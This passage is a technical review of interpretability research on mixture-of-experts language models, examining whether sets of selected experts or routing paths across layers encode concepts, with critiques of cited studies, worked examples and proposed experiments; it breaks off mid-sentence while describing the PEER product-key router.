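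Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, measured how much of the capacity gpt-oss-20b uses. They counted how often each set $S$ occurred in each layer on web text, and computed the entropy of the selection:

$$H = -\sum_S p(S)\,\log_2 p(S)$$

Over the 24 layers, the entropies sum to 206 bits, an average of 8.6 out of a possible 15.1 per layer. A router that chose evenly among about 380 sets of experts would also have 8.6 bits of entropy, so the model effectively uses about 1% of the possible sets, which is still twelve times the number of experts. But identifying one of the 131,072 latents in the autoencoder dictionary would take 17 bits if all were equally common, so one layer's selection can't, in general, identify even a single latent.

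Unequal use of experts and correlated selection both lower the entropy, and we can't tell from the total how much each contributes. Co-selection studies measure how often experts run on the same tokens. *OLMoE* (2024) reports little strong co-selection within the model's layers, apart from a few groups of two or three experts. In *FLAME-MoE* (2025), most pairs also rarely run together, but the highest co-selection score rises from 0.38 in layer 2 to 0.70 in layer 18. The score is the share of one expert's tokens on which the other also runs, so a score of 0.70 could result from correlated selection or from the other expert running on most tokens.

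Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that a few experts run on almost everything. They ran OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine domains. In each layer, they looked for experts whose average routing weight was among the top $k$ in more than 80% of the domains, and kept those with the best trade-offs between high rank and stable rank. They call this group a standing committee. In the layers they list as representative, it has two to five members and receives 30% to 70% of the routing weight.

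With a committee like this, combinations of experts would encode little, but the measurements may not describe ordinary tokens. Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded the routing at the last token of each question, where the model is about to answer, whatever the subject. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick saw a similar convergence in the last layers of gpt-oss-20b.

The Gini coefficients in *The Illusion of Specialization* also suggest that routing was measured at an unusual position in the text. The coefficient is 0 when all experts get equal weight and approaches 1 when a single expert gets all of it. A router that always gave equal weight to the same 8 of 64 experts would score 0.875, and OLMoE averages 0.896. The other two models also score slightly above the value for a router that never changes its selection. No router with a balanced load could score that high on ordinary text. Wang, Xu and colleagues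 offer results on web text as supplementary evidence, but a direct test would count the complete sets of experts selected at every token, since two experts that both rank highly on average may seldom be selected together.

They also tested whether the committee matters by suppressing it in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The share of correct answers fell from 39% to 12% when they did this in an early layer and to 3% in a late one, mostly because the model more often gave no answer. They acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare this with suppressing random experts or experts selected equally often.

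### A code with four experts

Consider a layer with four experts, A, B, C and D, that selects two per token. There are six possible pairs, and each of six concepts gets one of them:

| Concept | Added to the logits of A, B, C, D | Pair selected |
|---|---|---|
| Spices | 1, 1, 0, 0 | A and B |
| Contracts | 1, 0, 1, 0 | A and C |
| Tennis | 1, 0, 0, 1 | A and D |
| Knitting | 0, 1, 1, 0 | B and C |
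| Chemistry | 0, 1, 0, 1 | B and D |
| Preprocessor directives | 0, 0, 1, 1 | C and D |

If the concepts are equally common and appear one at a time, every expert runs on half of the tokens and the load is balanced. Each expert runs for three unrelated concepts, so if we know only that A runs, the concept could be any of three. If we know that B runs too, it must be spices. The experts are as polysemantic as those that Lasy and colleagues describe, but each set of experts selected together encodes a single concept.

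The code is less reliable when two concepts are active at once. Suppose a token contains spices at strength 1 and contracts at strength 0.6. The logits are 1.6, 1, 0.6 and 0, so A and B run, just as they would for spices alone. A's routing weight rises from 0.5 to 0.65, but tennis at strength 0.6 would have the same effect, so the weights don't identify the second concept either.

The combination of spices and directives is worse. When both are equally strong, every expert gets a logit of 1, so the slightest interference decides which two run. The router might select A and C, the pair for contracts, even though the token doesn't contain that concept. This happens because the six concepts share only three independent dimensions, and spices and directives have exactly opposite effects on the differences between logits.

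When three concepts are active, even the weakest can determine which experts run. For example, contracts at strength 1, chemistry at 0.9 and spices at 0.5 add up to logits of 1.5, 1.4, 1 and 0.9. Experts A and B have the two highest logits, so they run, just as they would if the token were mainly about spices.

A pair code therefore works best when one concept in the group dominates each token. The autoencoders for gpt-oss-20b use up to 128 latents per token, and no selection of four experts could identify all of them. The four experts could identify at most one strong feature or a common combination of features.

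### What selections reveal about the text

An observer who sees only the set of selected experts may be able to tell which feature is present, even if the rest of the model never uses that information. Showing that a set carries information therefore doesn't show that its members jointly affect what the model does.

The sets of experts selected for a token carry a lot of information about it. Nuriyev and Kulp trained networks to identify tokens from the unordered sets of experts that gpt-oss-20b selected. Given the sets for a single token, a small network identified the exact token 63.1% of the time, out of a vocabulary of 201,088. A larger network, given the sets for 32 consecutive tokens, correctly identified 91.2% of the tokens.

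Both networks received the selections from all 24 layers, and Nuriyev and Kulp didn't measure how much the networks could recover from fewer layers. Their results are therefore evidence about the selections in all the layers combined, not about the set in any one layer. The higher figure also depends partly on the regularities of language, since a network that has recovered most of a sentence can predict some of the rest.

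The results also don't show whether combinations matter, because more experts would help even if each provided information independently. Nuriyev and Kulp note that earlier work with logistic regression recovered less. Logistic regression gives each expert a fixed score for each possible token and adds up the scores. Running it on the same data as their small network would show how much considering experts jointly helps, although some of the gain could come from combinations of experts in different layers.

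An additive reader like this can decode many combination codes. To detect spices in the four-expert layer, it can score A and B at 1 each and the others at 0, with a threshold of 2. It fails if two separate pairs signal the same feature, such as A with B and C with D. If both pairs reach the threshold, the four scores add up to at least twice the threshold, so at least one of A with C and B with D must wrongly reach it too. A combination code must at least beat the best single expert. Beating the best additive reader is a stricter test, and would show that the meaning of a set isn't just a sum of clues from its members.

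Li and Zhou (2024), in *Your Mixture-of-Experts LLM Is Secretly an Embedding Model For Free*, used routing weights to compare and classify texts. For each text, they joined the softmax weights of all the experts in every layer at the last token into one vector, which has 1,024 entries for OLMoE. On 20 datasets, these vectors scored an average of 38.1, against 36.3 for the hidden state of the final layer. Combining the two raised the score to 42.7. But when a prompt asked the model to sum up the text in one word, the hidden state scored 53.7 and the routing weights 42.4.

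The routing weights contain more information than the selected sets, because they include weights for the experts that the router didn't select. They determine the logits up to a constant in each layer. The comparison with the hidden state also favors the routing weights, since they come from every layer and the hidden state comes from only one. Li and Zhou show that routing reflects the meaning of a text, but a router with one clear concept per expert could give the same result.

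Tang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Hidden Collaboration within Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, looked for groups of experts directly. They ran 2,812 exam questions through the model phi-moe, added up each expert's routing weights over all the tokens of a question, and used dictionary learning to find recurring groups. Some groups seemed to correspond to kinds of content, such as dates or mathematical calculation. But experts in a group can come from different layers, and totals for a whole question can't show that two experts ran on the same token. For example, an expert for nouns and an expert for verbs would both run in almost every question, but never on the same token.

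### Do the selected experts complement one another?

Experts in the same layer don't receive each other's outputs, so one selected expert can affect another's contribution only through the router's softmax. A pair of experts can have an effect beyond the sum of their individual effects only if a later part of the model responds to the combination, such as a neuron that fires only when both experts' outputs are present.

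The model may not need such a neuron, because each expert receives the whole hidden state. When A runs on a spice token, it can detect the spice directly and process it differently from tokens about contracts or tennis. An observer could then use the pair to identify spices, but the pair would add no information that the model didn't already have.

Experts that work on the same domain don't necessarily encode features together that none encodes alone. Zhou and colleagues identified the most important 1% of neurons for each domain and found that the 10% of experts with the most of these neurons held 53% to 84% of them. The work for a domain is thus concentrated in several experts, but their contributions could simply add up.

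Tian and colleagues tested whether the experts selected for a token work together by covering different parts of its hidden state. Although the parts covered by different experts overlap heavily, the selected sets fitted their tokens better than alternative sets with a similar load. A set might fit well because its members complement each other or because each one fits well by itself.

To separate these explanations, they ranked each token's selected experts by logit. Take the expert in third place, $s$. Its rival, $r$, is the highest-scoring expert that the router left out. Tian and colleagues added each of them to the two experts actually ranked above $s$, which we can call $P$, and then to substitute pairs, $W$. In each case they measured the novelty $q$, the fraction of the still unexplained hidden state that the newcomer's directions capture. The interaction is

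$$I = \big[q(s \mid P) - q(r \mid P)\big] - \big[q(s \mid W) - q(r \mid W)\big]$$

with the second bracket averaged over several substitutes. Suppose $s$ captures 30% and $r$ 20% after the substitutes, but only 10% and 7% after the actual experts. The lead of $s$ falls from 10 points to 3, so $I$ is −7 points. If the router chose experts to complement each other, the lead should grow in the actual company and $I$ should be positive.

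Across 39 comparisons in OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE-16B, the selected expert always beat its rival when combined with the other experts selected for the token. However, its advantage was always smaller with these companions than with substitutes, giving a negative interaction that averaged about −0.06. The sets thus seem to fit because each expert fits well by itself. Some narrowing of the advantage is expected, since the actual companions suit the same token and already cover much of what either candidate could add. Under the strictest matching of the substitutes, the average interaction for DeepSeekMoE-16B was closer to zero, at −0.018, but still negative.

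This is evidence against dividing the hidden state among the selected experts, but not against a combination code, because a perfect pair code would also produce a negative interaction. In the four-expert layer, suppose each concept has its own orthogonal direction and the token contains only spices. A receives spice tokens, so its directions capture the hidden state completely, and neither B nor the rival C can add anything. D never receives spices, so after D, B would capture everything and C nothing. B's lead over C is therefore 0 after A, the actual partner, and 1 after D, the substitute, which makes the interaction 0 − 1 = −1.

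The measure also describes only what goes into the experts, not what they compute, so Tian and colleagues tested whether adding the lower-ranked experts one at a time improved the model's predictions. It did in 24 of 39 cases, and the other 15 were inconclusive. In the last layer of OLMoE, adding the second expert reduced the loss by 0.091 nats (the usual unit of prediction error), and adding the eighth reduced it by 0.003. Experts with overlapping inputs can thus each contribute something useful, but these results could occur even if their contributions were independent of each other.

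*RAZOR* (2026), a study of pruning, measured how far the weighted outputs within groups of experts chosen for removal reinforced or cancelled each other, relative to a reference output. A ratio of 1 means they did neither on balance. For groups containing a quarter of the experts, the median ratio was 1.08 in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.99 in GLM-4.7-Flash. For groups containing half, it fell to 0.92 and 0.81, which indicates mild cancellation. These groups contain the experts that the method rated easiest to replace, so they are unlikely to show close cooperation.

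### How much of a selected set is arbitrary?

In much of OLMoE, changing the set of selected experts does no noticeable damage, which suggests that later layers don't rely on the exact set. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed the selected experts of one layer in order of weight and measured the change in the prediction at the same token. In the layers they tested between 0 and 9 (counting from zero), removing seven of the eight experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats. In layer 15, the last one, removing two raised it by 0.155 nats, and removing seven raised it by 0.431.

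Removing all but one expert destroys any code that needs two or more. So in the early and middle layers, the prediction for a typical token doesn't depend on such a code in any single layer. But the set of experts could still matter a great deal for a few tokens without changing the average much, and Engmann and colleagues didn't measure effects on later tokens, which could receive the information through attention.

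*UniPool* (2026) reports a similarly small effect from choosing experts at random. In three models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, replacing the router of one layer in the deeper half of the model with random assignment lowered average accuracy on five tasks by 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points. Other layers may have compensated, so this doesn't mean that a model could do without any routers.

Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, show where the choice matters. They took correct solutions to hard mathematics problems and, at each token, compared the selected set in one layer with 32 alternatives of the same size. To produce the alternatives, they added random noise to the logits of the 32 highest-scoring experts. They then recorded the probability that the model gave to the next token of the solution. They called a token confident if this probability averaged over 90% across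 the alternatives, and fragile if it averaged 50% or less. These are the results for the final layer:

| Model | Confident tokens | Probability, actual set / best of 33 | Fragile tokens | Probability, actual set / best of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78.7% | 99.6% / 99.8% | 6.9% | 40.2% / 60.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.8% | 99.2% / 99.6% | 12.8% | 26.2% / 38.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 67.0% | 99.5% / 99.8% | 11.9% | 42.6% / 67.5% |
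| OLMoE | 52.5% | 99.9% / 99.9% | 14.8% | 57.3% / 78.1% |

For more than half of the tokens in every model, many different sets of experts would have done about equally well. On fragile tokens, different sets lead to quite different predictions, and the router often doesn't select the better ones. In Qwen3, the router's choice was the best of the 33 sets for only 0.8% of fragile tokens, compared with 3% expected by chance.

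The gap between the actual set and the best one overstates the router's mistakes, because the best of 33 sets will usually beat any particular one. The router could also select well and still come first less often than chance, because the alternatives are random departures from its selection and so are more likely to produce both the best and the worst results. The actual set was among the top ten for 37% of these tokens, slightly more than the 30% expected by chance. Yoon and colleagues also retrained only the final router to favor the better sets, which slightly raised success rates on competition problems in Qwen3 and gpt-oss-20b. This suggests that a linear router can select some of the better sets.

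Fragile tokens are the relevant ones for testing whether experts encode features in combination. But comparing whole sets of experts can't show whether a set improves a prediction through a joint effect or because one of its members is useful.

Different sets of experts can also produce nearly the same output. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) studied models made by merging others, whose routers often select different experts from the originals. When the hidden state and the experts were held fixed, the outputs of the old and new sets had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.98. The outputs of the dropped experts and their replacements were nearly orthogonal, with similarities of 0.04 to 0.10. Random replacements with the same overlap and weights scored only 0.11 to 0.15 lower than the new sets, so much of the agreement must come from the experts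 that the two sets shared, and the experts that change may matter little to the output.

Near-ties make the marginal members of a set even less dependable. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) compared training runs that divided the computation among processors differently, which slightly changes how numbers are rounded. Early in training, near-ties made up 2.7% of routing decisions with 8 experts and 23.3% with 64. By the end, runs with 32 or 64 experts disagreed on essentially all routing decisions, but their outputs differed no more than those of runs with fewer experts. The paper suggests that many small experts are largely interchangeable, but the comparison doesn't establish this for experts within one model, because each run trained its experts to suit its own routing. The meaning of any particular set of experts is therefore specific to a run.

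Larger disturbances to routing do affect the output. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added noise to routing and found that, as the noise increased, the token the model had originally ranked first fell steadily in rank. Routing as a whole therefore matters, even if the exact set of experts chosen in one layer often doesn't.

### An experiment that would demonstrate a combination code

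A convincing experiment would start with a single layer and a list of features identified without using the routing, for instance by an autoencoder trained on the router's input. It would then predict each feature on new text from the best single expert, from an additive score over the selected experts, and from the full set of selected experts. The predictions should also hold among occurrences of the same token. Otherwise, a set that only identifies the word "saffron" would be mistaken for one that encodes spices.

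If a pair of experts identifies a feature much better than either expert does alone, the next step is to test whether the model uses the pair. The test would involve running the model on tokens that have the feature, first with both experts in place, then with each one removed, and then with both removed, while keeping the other experts' weights fixed. The outcome measured should be specific to the feature, such as the probability of words related to spices, because the overall loss also depends on everything else in the token.

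*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) made this kind of comparison for attention heads in GPT-2, a small dense model. Removing a group of eleven heads together caused damage of 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 total from removing each head alone. For random groups of the same size, the two figures were roughly equal. The excess arose because some heads act as backups for others, so removing one alone has little effect.

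A combination code should give the opposite result. If registering spices requires both A and B, removing either one destroys the whole effect, and removing both does no further damage. The joint damage would then be about half the sum of the damage from removing each expert alone. Damage can also level off for other reasons, such as a probability that is already near zero, so one would need to compare the result with pairs of equally active experts that don't identify the feature.

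The most direct test would be to take the outputs of A and B from spice tokens and insert them, separately and together, into tokens unrelated to spices. If only the two outputs together made later layers respond as though spices were present, the combination would carry the feature. If A's output alone were enough, the model wouldn't need the combination, though an observer could still use it to identify spice tokens.

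The choice of layer matters too. In OLMoE, removing experts has the clearest effects in the last layer, but there is no later layer to respond to a combination of experts. The early layers have many layers after them, but removing most of the selected experts there barely changes the prediction. Layers 10 to 14, which Engmann and colleagues left out of their progressive removals, might be a better place to start.

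## Do paths across layers encode concepts more cleanly than single experts?

One layer's choice of experts in gpt-oss-20b carries about 8.6 bits, too few to identify a narrow feature. But the model has 24 layers, each with its own router, so a token's path through the experts could identify a concept even if every expert on the path runs for many concepts. Ye and colleagues claim that paths do identify concepts this way, and conclude that the natural thing to interpret is the path rather than the single expert. Lasy and colleagues also suggest that paths may be easier to interpret than experts, though they didn't test this.

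### Parts of speech

Researchers had already found grammatical information in paths. In *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024) ran 5,000 English sentences through six models and trained a small network to predict each token's part of speech from its path. The network was right for 75% to 89% of tokens, depending on the model, when given all the selected experts, and for 72% to 88% when given only the top-ranked expert in each layer, so the lower-ranked experts added little.

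Looking up each word's most common part of speech scored 91%. The network wasn't given the word, but it may have inferred the word from the path, and then the part of speech from the word. Antoine and colleagues allowed the same word to appear in both the training and the test data, and Nuriyev and Kulp later showed that the full selections in gpt-oss-20b identify the exact token 63% of the time. Words like "run" and "light", whose part of speech depends on context, would make a better test.

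### One token in three roles

Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the token fixed. They had language models write text containing a colon in one of three roles: before a type in Python code, before a list or explanation, and between hours and minutes. For 500 of these colons, they recorded the top-ranked expert in each of the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and drew the paths as lines. Expert numbers are arbitrary, so they reordered the experts within each layer to reduce crossings, using the same order for all three roles. The lines for each role form a visibly different bundle.

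This evidence is a drawing and doesn't measure how well the path predicts the role. In a follow-up, *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) report that the three uses are routed to different experts in 26 of the 32 layers they examined. Routing clearly depends on more than the token. But if the experts differ in most layers, a single layer may be enough to tell the roles apart. Distinguishing three equally common roles takes only 1.6 bits, and the identity of the top-ranked expert out of 128 can carry up to 7 bits.

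The colon's roles also appear in different contexts, so the paths may reflect the kind of text as much as the colon's function. A harder test would compare two colons in the same program, one in a type annotation and one that introduces a list in a comment on the next line.

### Groups of tokens with the same path

In the main test, Ye and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish web text through gpt-oss-20b. They recorded each token's top-ranked expert in layers 8 to 16, where they had found the least information about language and token identity in the router-visible part. They then grouped tokens that shared the same top-ranked expert in every one of these nine layers.

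One group contains "overseas" and two Chinese words with much the same meaning. Another contains cholesterol, sugar, the Chinese term for blood lipids and the Spanish word for fat. A third contains the brand names Adidas, Lenovo (in Chinese) and McDonald. Ye and colleagues describe these as representative of thousands of similarly coherent groups.

To find out where this structure comes from, they compared the router-visible part of the hidden state with the router-blind part and with the whole. They used k-means, a standard method that divides points into a chosen number of clusters by distance. In each layer they made 32 clusters, to match the number of experts, and then grouped tokens that fell into the same cluster in all nine layers. They sampled 100 groups of each kind, used an automated scorer to discard the uninterpretable ones, and counted the distinct tokens among ten examples from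 each remaining group:

| Clusters made from | Groups rated interpretable | Distinct tokens per ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Router-visible part | at least 95% | 4.3 |
| Router-blind part | at least 95% | 1.1 |
| Whole hidden state | at least 95% | 1.4 |

The paper's abstract calls the visible clusters "substantially more monosemantic" than those of the full hidden state. The numbers don't support that, since nearly all the groups of every kind passed. Ten occurrences of "sugar" have a single meaning, and so does a mixture of "sugar", "cholesterol" and "fat", though the mixture is more abstract. The experiment is evidence that the visible part groups different words by a shared function, but not that those groups have cleaner meanings.

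Even the difference in variety needs careful interpretation. The count treats "exhibition", "Exhibition" and "exhibitions" as three tokens, and there is no figure for how many groups span more than one language. Random subspaces as small as the visible part might also blur the differences between similar words, but, as with the probes, there is no comparison with them.

The table also describes clusters, not expert paths. Ye and colleagues reasonably chose k-means because exact path matching works only for the visible part, but they give no corresponding figures for the paths themselves.

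### Thirty-five trillion paths

With 32 experts in each of nine layers, the number of possible top-1 paths is

$$32^9 = 2^{45} \approx 35 \text{ trillion}$$

or about 3.5 million for every token in the sample. If each token took a path at random, we would expect only one or two pairs among all 10 million tokens to match. Thousands of groups can't be an accident.

But they could be coherent simply because they are so small. Suppose two nearly identical hidden states share a top-ranked expert 90% of the time in each layer, and two loosely related ones do so 50% of the time. In one layer, the first pair is less than twice as likely to match. If the layers were independent, the chances of matching in all nine would be

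$$0.9^9 \approx 0.39, \qquad 0.5^9 \approx 0.002$$

so the first pair would be about 200 times as likely to match. Exact matching throws out nearly everything except very similar hidden states, and tokens with very similar hidden states usually have related meanings.

Ye and colleagues argue that coarse decisions combine into precise ones, but this doesn't require the routers to have learned anything. A random matrix also tends to give similar vectors the same top-scoring row, which computer scientists use to find near-duplicates in large collections. If random routers produced equally coherent groups, the coherence would come from the hidden states, and the paths would just be a way to find similar ones.

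In the k-means results, the blind part's groups passed the interpretability check just as often, even though that part can't affect routing in its own layer. Dividing the hidden states finely enough seems to produce interpretable groups whichever part one uses.

A good baseline would therefore be an equally fine partition made with random routers. Shuffling tokens among groups of the same sizes would be too weak a test, because almost any method based on the hidden state would beat it. The random routers would be random matrices applied to the recorded hidden states, after subtracting the states' average so that one row doesn't score highest nearly every time. The matrices would be adjusted until the groups had about the same sizes as the real ones. One could then compare how coherent the groups are and how many different words and languages they contain. If the learned routers did better,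 their paths would add something beyond what a random partition of the hidden states provides.

### How much of the text do the groups cover?

Ye and colleagues don't report how many of the 10 million tokens share a path with others. If there were 5,000 coherent groups of 20 tokens each, they would cover 1% of the sample.

Coverage was low in a smaller model with published counts. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (Gu, Likhomanenko et al., 2026) recorded top-1 paths for 7.18 million tokens through 24 layers of 16 experts. The tokens took 6,263,708 different paths, an average of 1.15 tokens per path. At least about 74% of the tokens therefore had a path to themselves, with the minimum reached if every shared path had exactly two tokens. That share would probably be lower for nine layers than for 24, but it shows how quickly exact matches run out.

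Gu and colleagues nevertheless say that tokens cluster into a small fraction of the possible paths. With about $10^{29}$ possible paths and only 7 million tokens, this would be true however the tokens were routed. The measured entropy of 22.2 bits is close to 22.8 bits, the maximum for a sample of this size, so many more paths may be in use than the sample shows. Gu and colleagues do show that some common paths handle mostly punctuation, names, verbs of speech or expressions of time. These examples, like the brand names and nutrients, come from paths that enough tokens share to be worth examining.

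Most of this variety may be unnecessary. Gu and colleagues also trained a version in which each block of consecutive layers shares one router. Early in training, they identified its 500 most common paths and allowed only those for the rest of the run. Average accuracy was 48.86%, against 48.71% without the restriction. It was 48.18% with 100 paths and 46.22% with 10. A model trained this way can evidently do well with a few hundred paths, so each path must serve many concepts.

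If a path encodes religion, most tokens on it should be about religion, and most religion tokens should follow that path or a similar one. Requiring an exact match makes the first condition easy to meet and the second hard. Athmaram and colleagues measured the share of tokens whose top-ranked expert in a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B was the most common one. The average was 47% for religion tokens and 19% for generic ones. If agreement were independent from layer to layer, only about one religion token in 900 would follow the most common choice through nine layers. The real share must be higher because successive choices are correlated, but a concept is probably still spread over many exact paths.

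### Comparing like with like

The paper's title contrasts polysemantic experts with monosemantic paths, but the groups of tokens being compared also differ greatly in size. If all experts in a gpt-oss-20b layer were used equally, each would rank first for about 312,500 of the 10 million tokens. A group of 20 tokens could easily share one narrow meaning, but a group that large could not.

A fairer comparison would use paths and single-layer sets that divide tokens about equally finely. Taking the top-ranked expert in each of three layers gives 32,768 possible paths, close to the 35,960 sets of four experts that a single layer can select. If the paths predicted concepts on new text better than the sets did, following tokens across layers would have a real advantage. Since routers use some paths and sets far more often than others, the comparison should match entropy as well as the number of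 possibilities.

Using only the top-ranked expert is another weakness. Athmaram and colleagues report that this expert's typical weight in Qwen3-30B-A3B is about 0.42, so a top-1 path ignores experts that supply more than half of the mixture. The path is also sensitive to near-ties. If the two highest logits are 2.00 and 1.99, a tiny disturbance swaps their order and changes the path, although the same experts run with nearly the same weights. If each layer had a 5% chance of such a swap, 37% of nine-layer paths would change.

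Exact matching on all four experts would be even worse, because there are about $10^{41}$ possible sequences. A better method would be to count how many experts two tokens share in each layer, add up the counts, and check whether the pairs with the highest totals have related meanings.

Including all the selected experts may also reintroduce information about surface form. Ye and colleagues present paths as largely independent of wording, while Nuriyev and Kulp's decoder recovers the exact word from them in most cases. Both results can be true, since Nuriyev and Kulp used four experts in each of the 24 layers, including the first and last, where Ye and colleagues also found more information about token identity. Paths for related words can also be similar enough to form groups but different enough for a trained decoder to tell the words apart. Running the decoder on only the top-ranked experts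 of layers 8 to 16 would show how much of the wording those paths leave out.

### Forcing tokens onto a path

The evidence so far is observational, but Athmaram and colleagues intervened on paths to test how they affect the model. For each concept or role, they took a few example tokens and found the most common top-ranked expert in each layer. While the model generated text, they added 8 to that expert's logit in each of a band of layers and let the router choose the other seven experts as usual. This did not change the hidden state in the first steered layer, so the intervention acted only through the choice and weighting of experts.

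The colon gave the clearest result. Pushing a colon in Python code onto the clock-time path raised the share of digits in the characters the model wrote next from 9% to 79%, while a random path gave 2%. Part of this increase came from digits making further digits more likely, since steering only the first four tokens raised the share to 60%.

Concept paths had a weaker effect. A religion path built from Chinese words made English religious words about seven times as likely as a random path did, which supports the claim that paths carry meaning across languages. But their probability was under 1%, and the text hardly changed. Of nine concepts, religion and money steered strongly, law steered weakly, and the other six had no reliable effect. The nature path made religious words more likely and nature words less likely, which is hard to reconcile with each path having one clean meaning.

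The intervention was also strong. It raised the target expert's weight from about 0.42 to 0.96, so one expert supplied nearly all of the mixture in each steered layer. When Athmaram and colleagues set the weight to 0.42, religious words were still 3.45 times as likely as in the unmodified model. The effect disappeared at 0.125, an equal share among eight experts.

None of this shows that the sequence of experts matters, rather than just the individual experts in it. Steering the whole middle band worked much better than steering only the few experts that Chinese and English words had in common, but sixteen experts would also do more than a few if each added a small effect independently. One could check this by steering each layer alone and comparing the sum of the effects with the effect of steering the full path. Athmaram and colleagues removed single experts that the model had selected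 on its own and found no reliable loss specific to the concept, but they haven't yet removed a whole path.

### Whole texts are harder to read

Wang and colleagues, who trace routing to the geometry of hidden states, are much more pessimistic about interpreting it. They took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition mathematics questions and fed the solutions to three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the load. They then measured the overlap between two solutions as the share of experts in either set that belonged to both. The overlap was about 60% both for two models' solutions to the same question and for one model's solutions to different questions. It was much higher for one model's repeated solutions to the same question.

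They conclude that changing the model that wrote a solution alters the routing as much as changing the question does. That seems right, but in the abstract they go further and claim that overlap between different models' solutions to the same question is no higher than overlap between different questions. They changed either the model or the question, never both, so they didn't measure the overlap between different models on different questions. If that overlap were 45%, the question would matter quite a lot.

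The 60% is also hard to judge without knowing how large the sets are. Two random sets that each contain three quarters of the experts overlap by 60% on average, while two that each contain half overlap by about 33%. Over a long solution, it could easily take most of the experts to handle 80% of the load.

These results don't contradict the claim about paths, because adding up expert use over a text discards the paths. Suppose that in one text, half the tokens go from expert 1 to expert 3 and half from 2 to 4, while in another, half go from 1 to 4 and half from 2 to 3. Every expert has the same load in both texts, but the texts have no path in common. Even if every path had only one meaning, a solution full of equations would still use different experts from one written mostly in prose.

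The two papers do disagree about the effect of wording. If routing in the middle layers ignored wording, we might expect different solutions to the same question to be routed more similarly there, but Wang and colleagues found about the same gap in every layer. The solutions may also differ in method, though, so paraphrases of a single solution would be a better test. Bandarkar and colleagues had earlier found that translations into well-supported languages get similar routing in the middle layers, which favours Ye and colleagues' view.

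In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, even unrelated prompts can get nearly identical routing. To test how general this was, Wang and colleagues kept only 12 of the 32 experts in those layers, chosen by their use on one handwritten paragraph. Doing this in the last two layers raised the loss by less than 10% on prompts about four topics, but the loss rose substantially when the text also included answers. The last part of a path therefore carries little information about a prompt's topic, at least in this model. The effect was weaker without gpt-oss-20b's chat formatting, and nothing comparable appeared in a version of ERNIE-4.5 trained to follow instructions but not to reason.

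Layers 8 to 16 come well before this collapse, and Ye and colleagues used ordinary web text, so again there is no direct contradiction. But it matters which layers a path includes. In OLMoE, deeper layers separated tasks better. Avinash (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, gave the model 80 prompts for code, mathematics, stories and factual questions, and counted how often each expert ran in each layer. A simple classifier identified the task from these counts 92.5% of the time, and routing differed most between tasks around layer 13 of 16. The study is small, and prompts for the same task probably share some wording. The counts also include 32 tokens of each reply, where Wang and colleagues would expect the routing to diverge anyway.

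A model computes the same hidden states for a given text and context whether it is reading the text or writing it, so the divergence must come from the reply's content and its position after the prompt. One could test whether a path keeps its meaning by putting the same sentence in a prompt and in a reply, then comparing its tokens' paths layer by layer.

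## Do many more, smaller experts relieve the router?

With 32 or 128 experts in a layer, a model can't give every concept its own expert. One obvious remedy is a very large number of tiny experts. If each held a single concept, its selection would have only one meaning, and nobody would need to decode sets or paths of experts. Several research groups built models with many tiny experts between 2024 and 2026, the largest with over a million in a layer.

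### What one concept per expert asks of the router

Tiny experts remove the problem with load balancing. If a layer selects 128 of 1,048,576 experts, an evenly loaded expert runs on only one token in 8,192, compared with one in eight in gpt-oss-20b.

A one-to-one match also requires each concept to go to the same expert every time. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) reports something close to this. In every layer, more than half of the 1,048,576 latents in its dictionary each had exactly one dominant expert. But in a layer of 128 experts, the average expert would then dominate over 4,000 latents, so it would not be specific to one concept.

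The harder part is finding the right expert among so many. The router compares each token with one key vector per expert (in an ordinary router, the keys are the rows of the matrix). Ordinary models have fewer experts than hidden dimensions, so their keys could all be orthogonal. Once there are more keys than dimensions, some must overlap. For $N$ keys of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, a standard result called the Welch bound says that

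$$\max_{i \ne j} |k_i \cdot k_j| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{N-d}{d(N-1)}}$$

For 1,024 keys in 64 dimensions, the bound is 0.12, but a typical random key has a neighbour with a cosine similarity of about 0.4. The experts themselves are then in superposition in the routing space, because a token that matches one key also partly matches others.

Overlap between keys does no harm when a token contains one concept, because the right expert scores 1 and the best wrong expert scores 0.4. Now suppose a token contains several concepts, and each adds its key at equal strength to the router's input vector. With four concepts and random keys, the right experts score about 1, give or take 0.2, and the best of the 1,020 wrong experts scores about 0.8. With eight concepts, the best wrong expert scores about 1.1, which is higher than most of the right ones.

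Adding experts makes it harder for the right expert to score highest, because it has to outscore more wrong ones. With a million random keys instead of 1,024, the best score among the wrong experts would be about 50% higher. Longer keys help, because a million logits computed from a 64-dimensional vector still have only 64 independent dimensions.

Training can improve on random keys, for example by separating the keys of concepts that often occur together. Missing the right expert is a more serious mistake than selecting a wrong one, which may do little harm. If an expert has a single neuron that reads the full hidden state, the neuron can stay nearly inactive when its concept is absent.

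### Two short keys for a million experts

Xu Owen He (2024), in *Mixture of A Million Experts*, introduced a layer called PEER with 1,048,576 experts, each of which is a single neuron. Comparing every token with a million keys would be too slow, so PEER uses product keys, an older technique in which two short keys jointly address an expert. There are 1,024 possible first halves $c_i$ and 1,024 possible second halves $c'_j$, and each pair is one expert. The router turns the hidden state into a query vector, splits it into $q_1$ and $q_2$, and scores expert $(i,j)$ as

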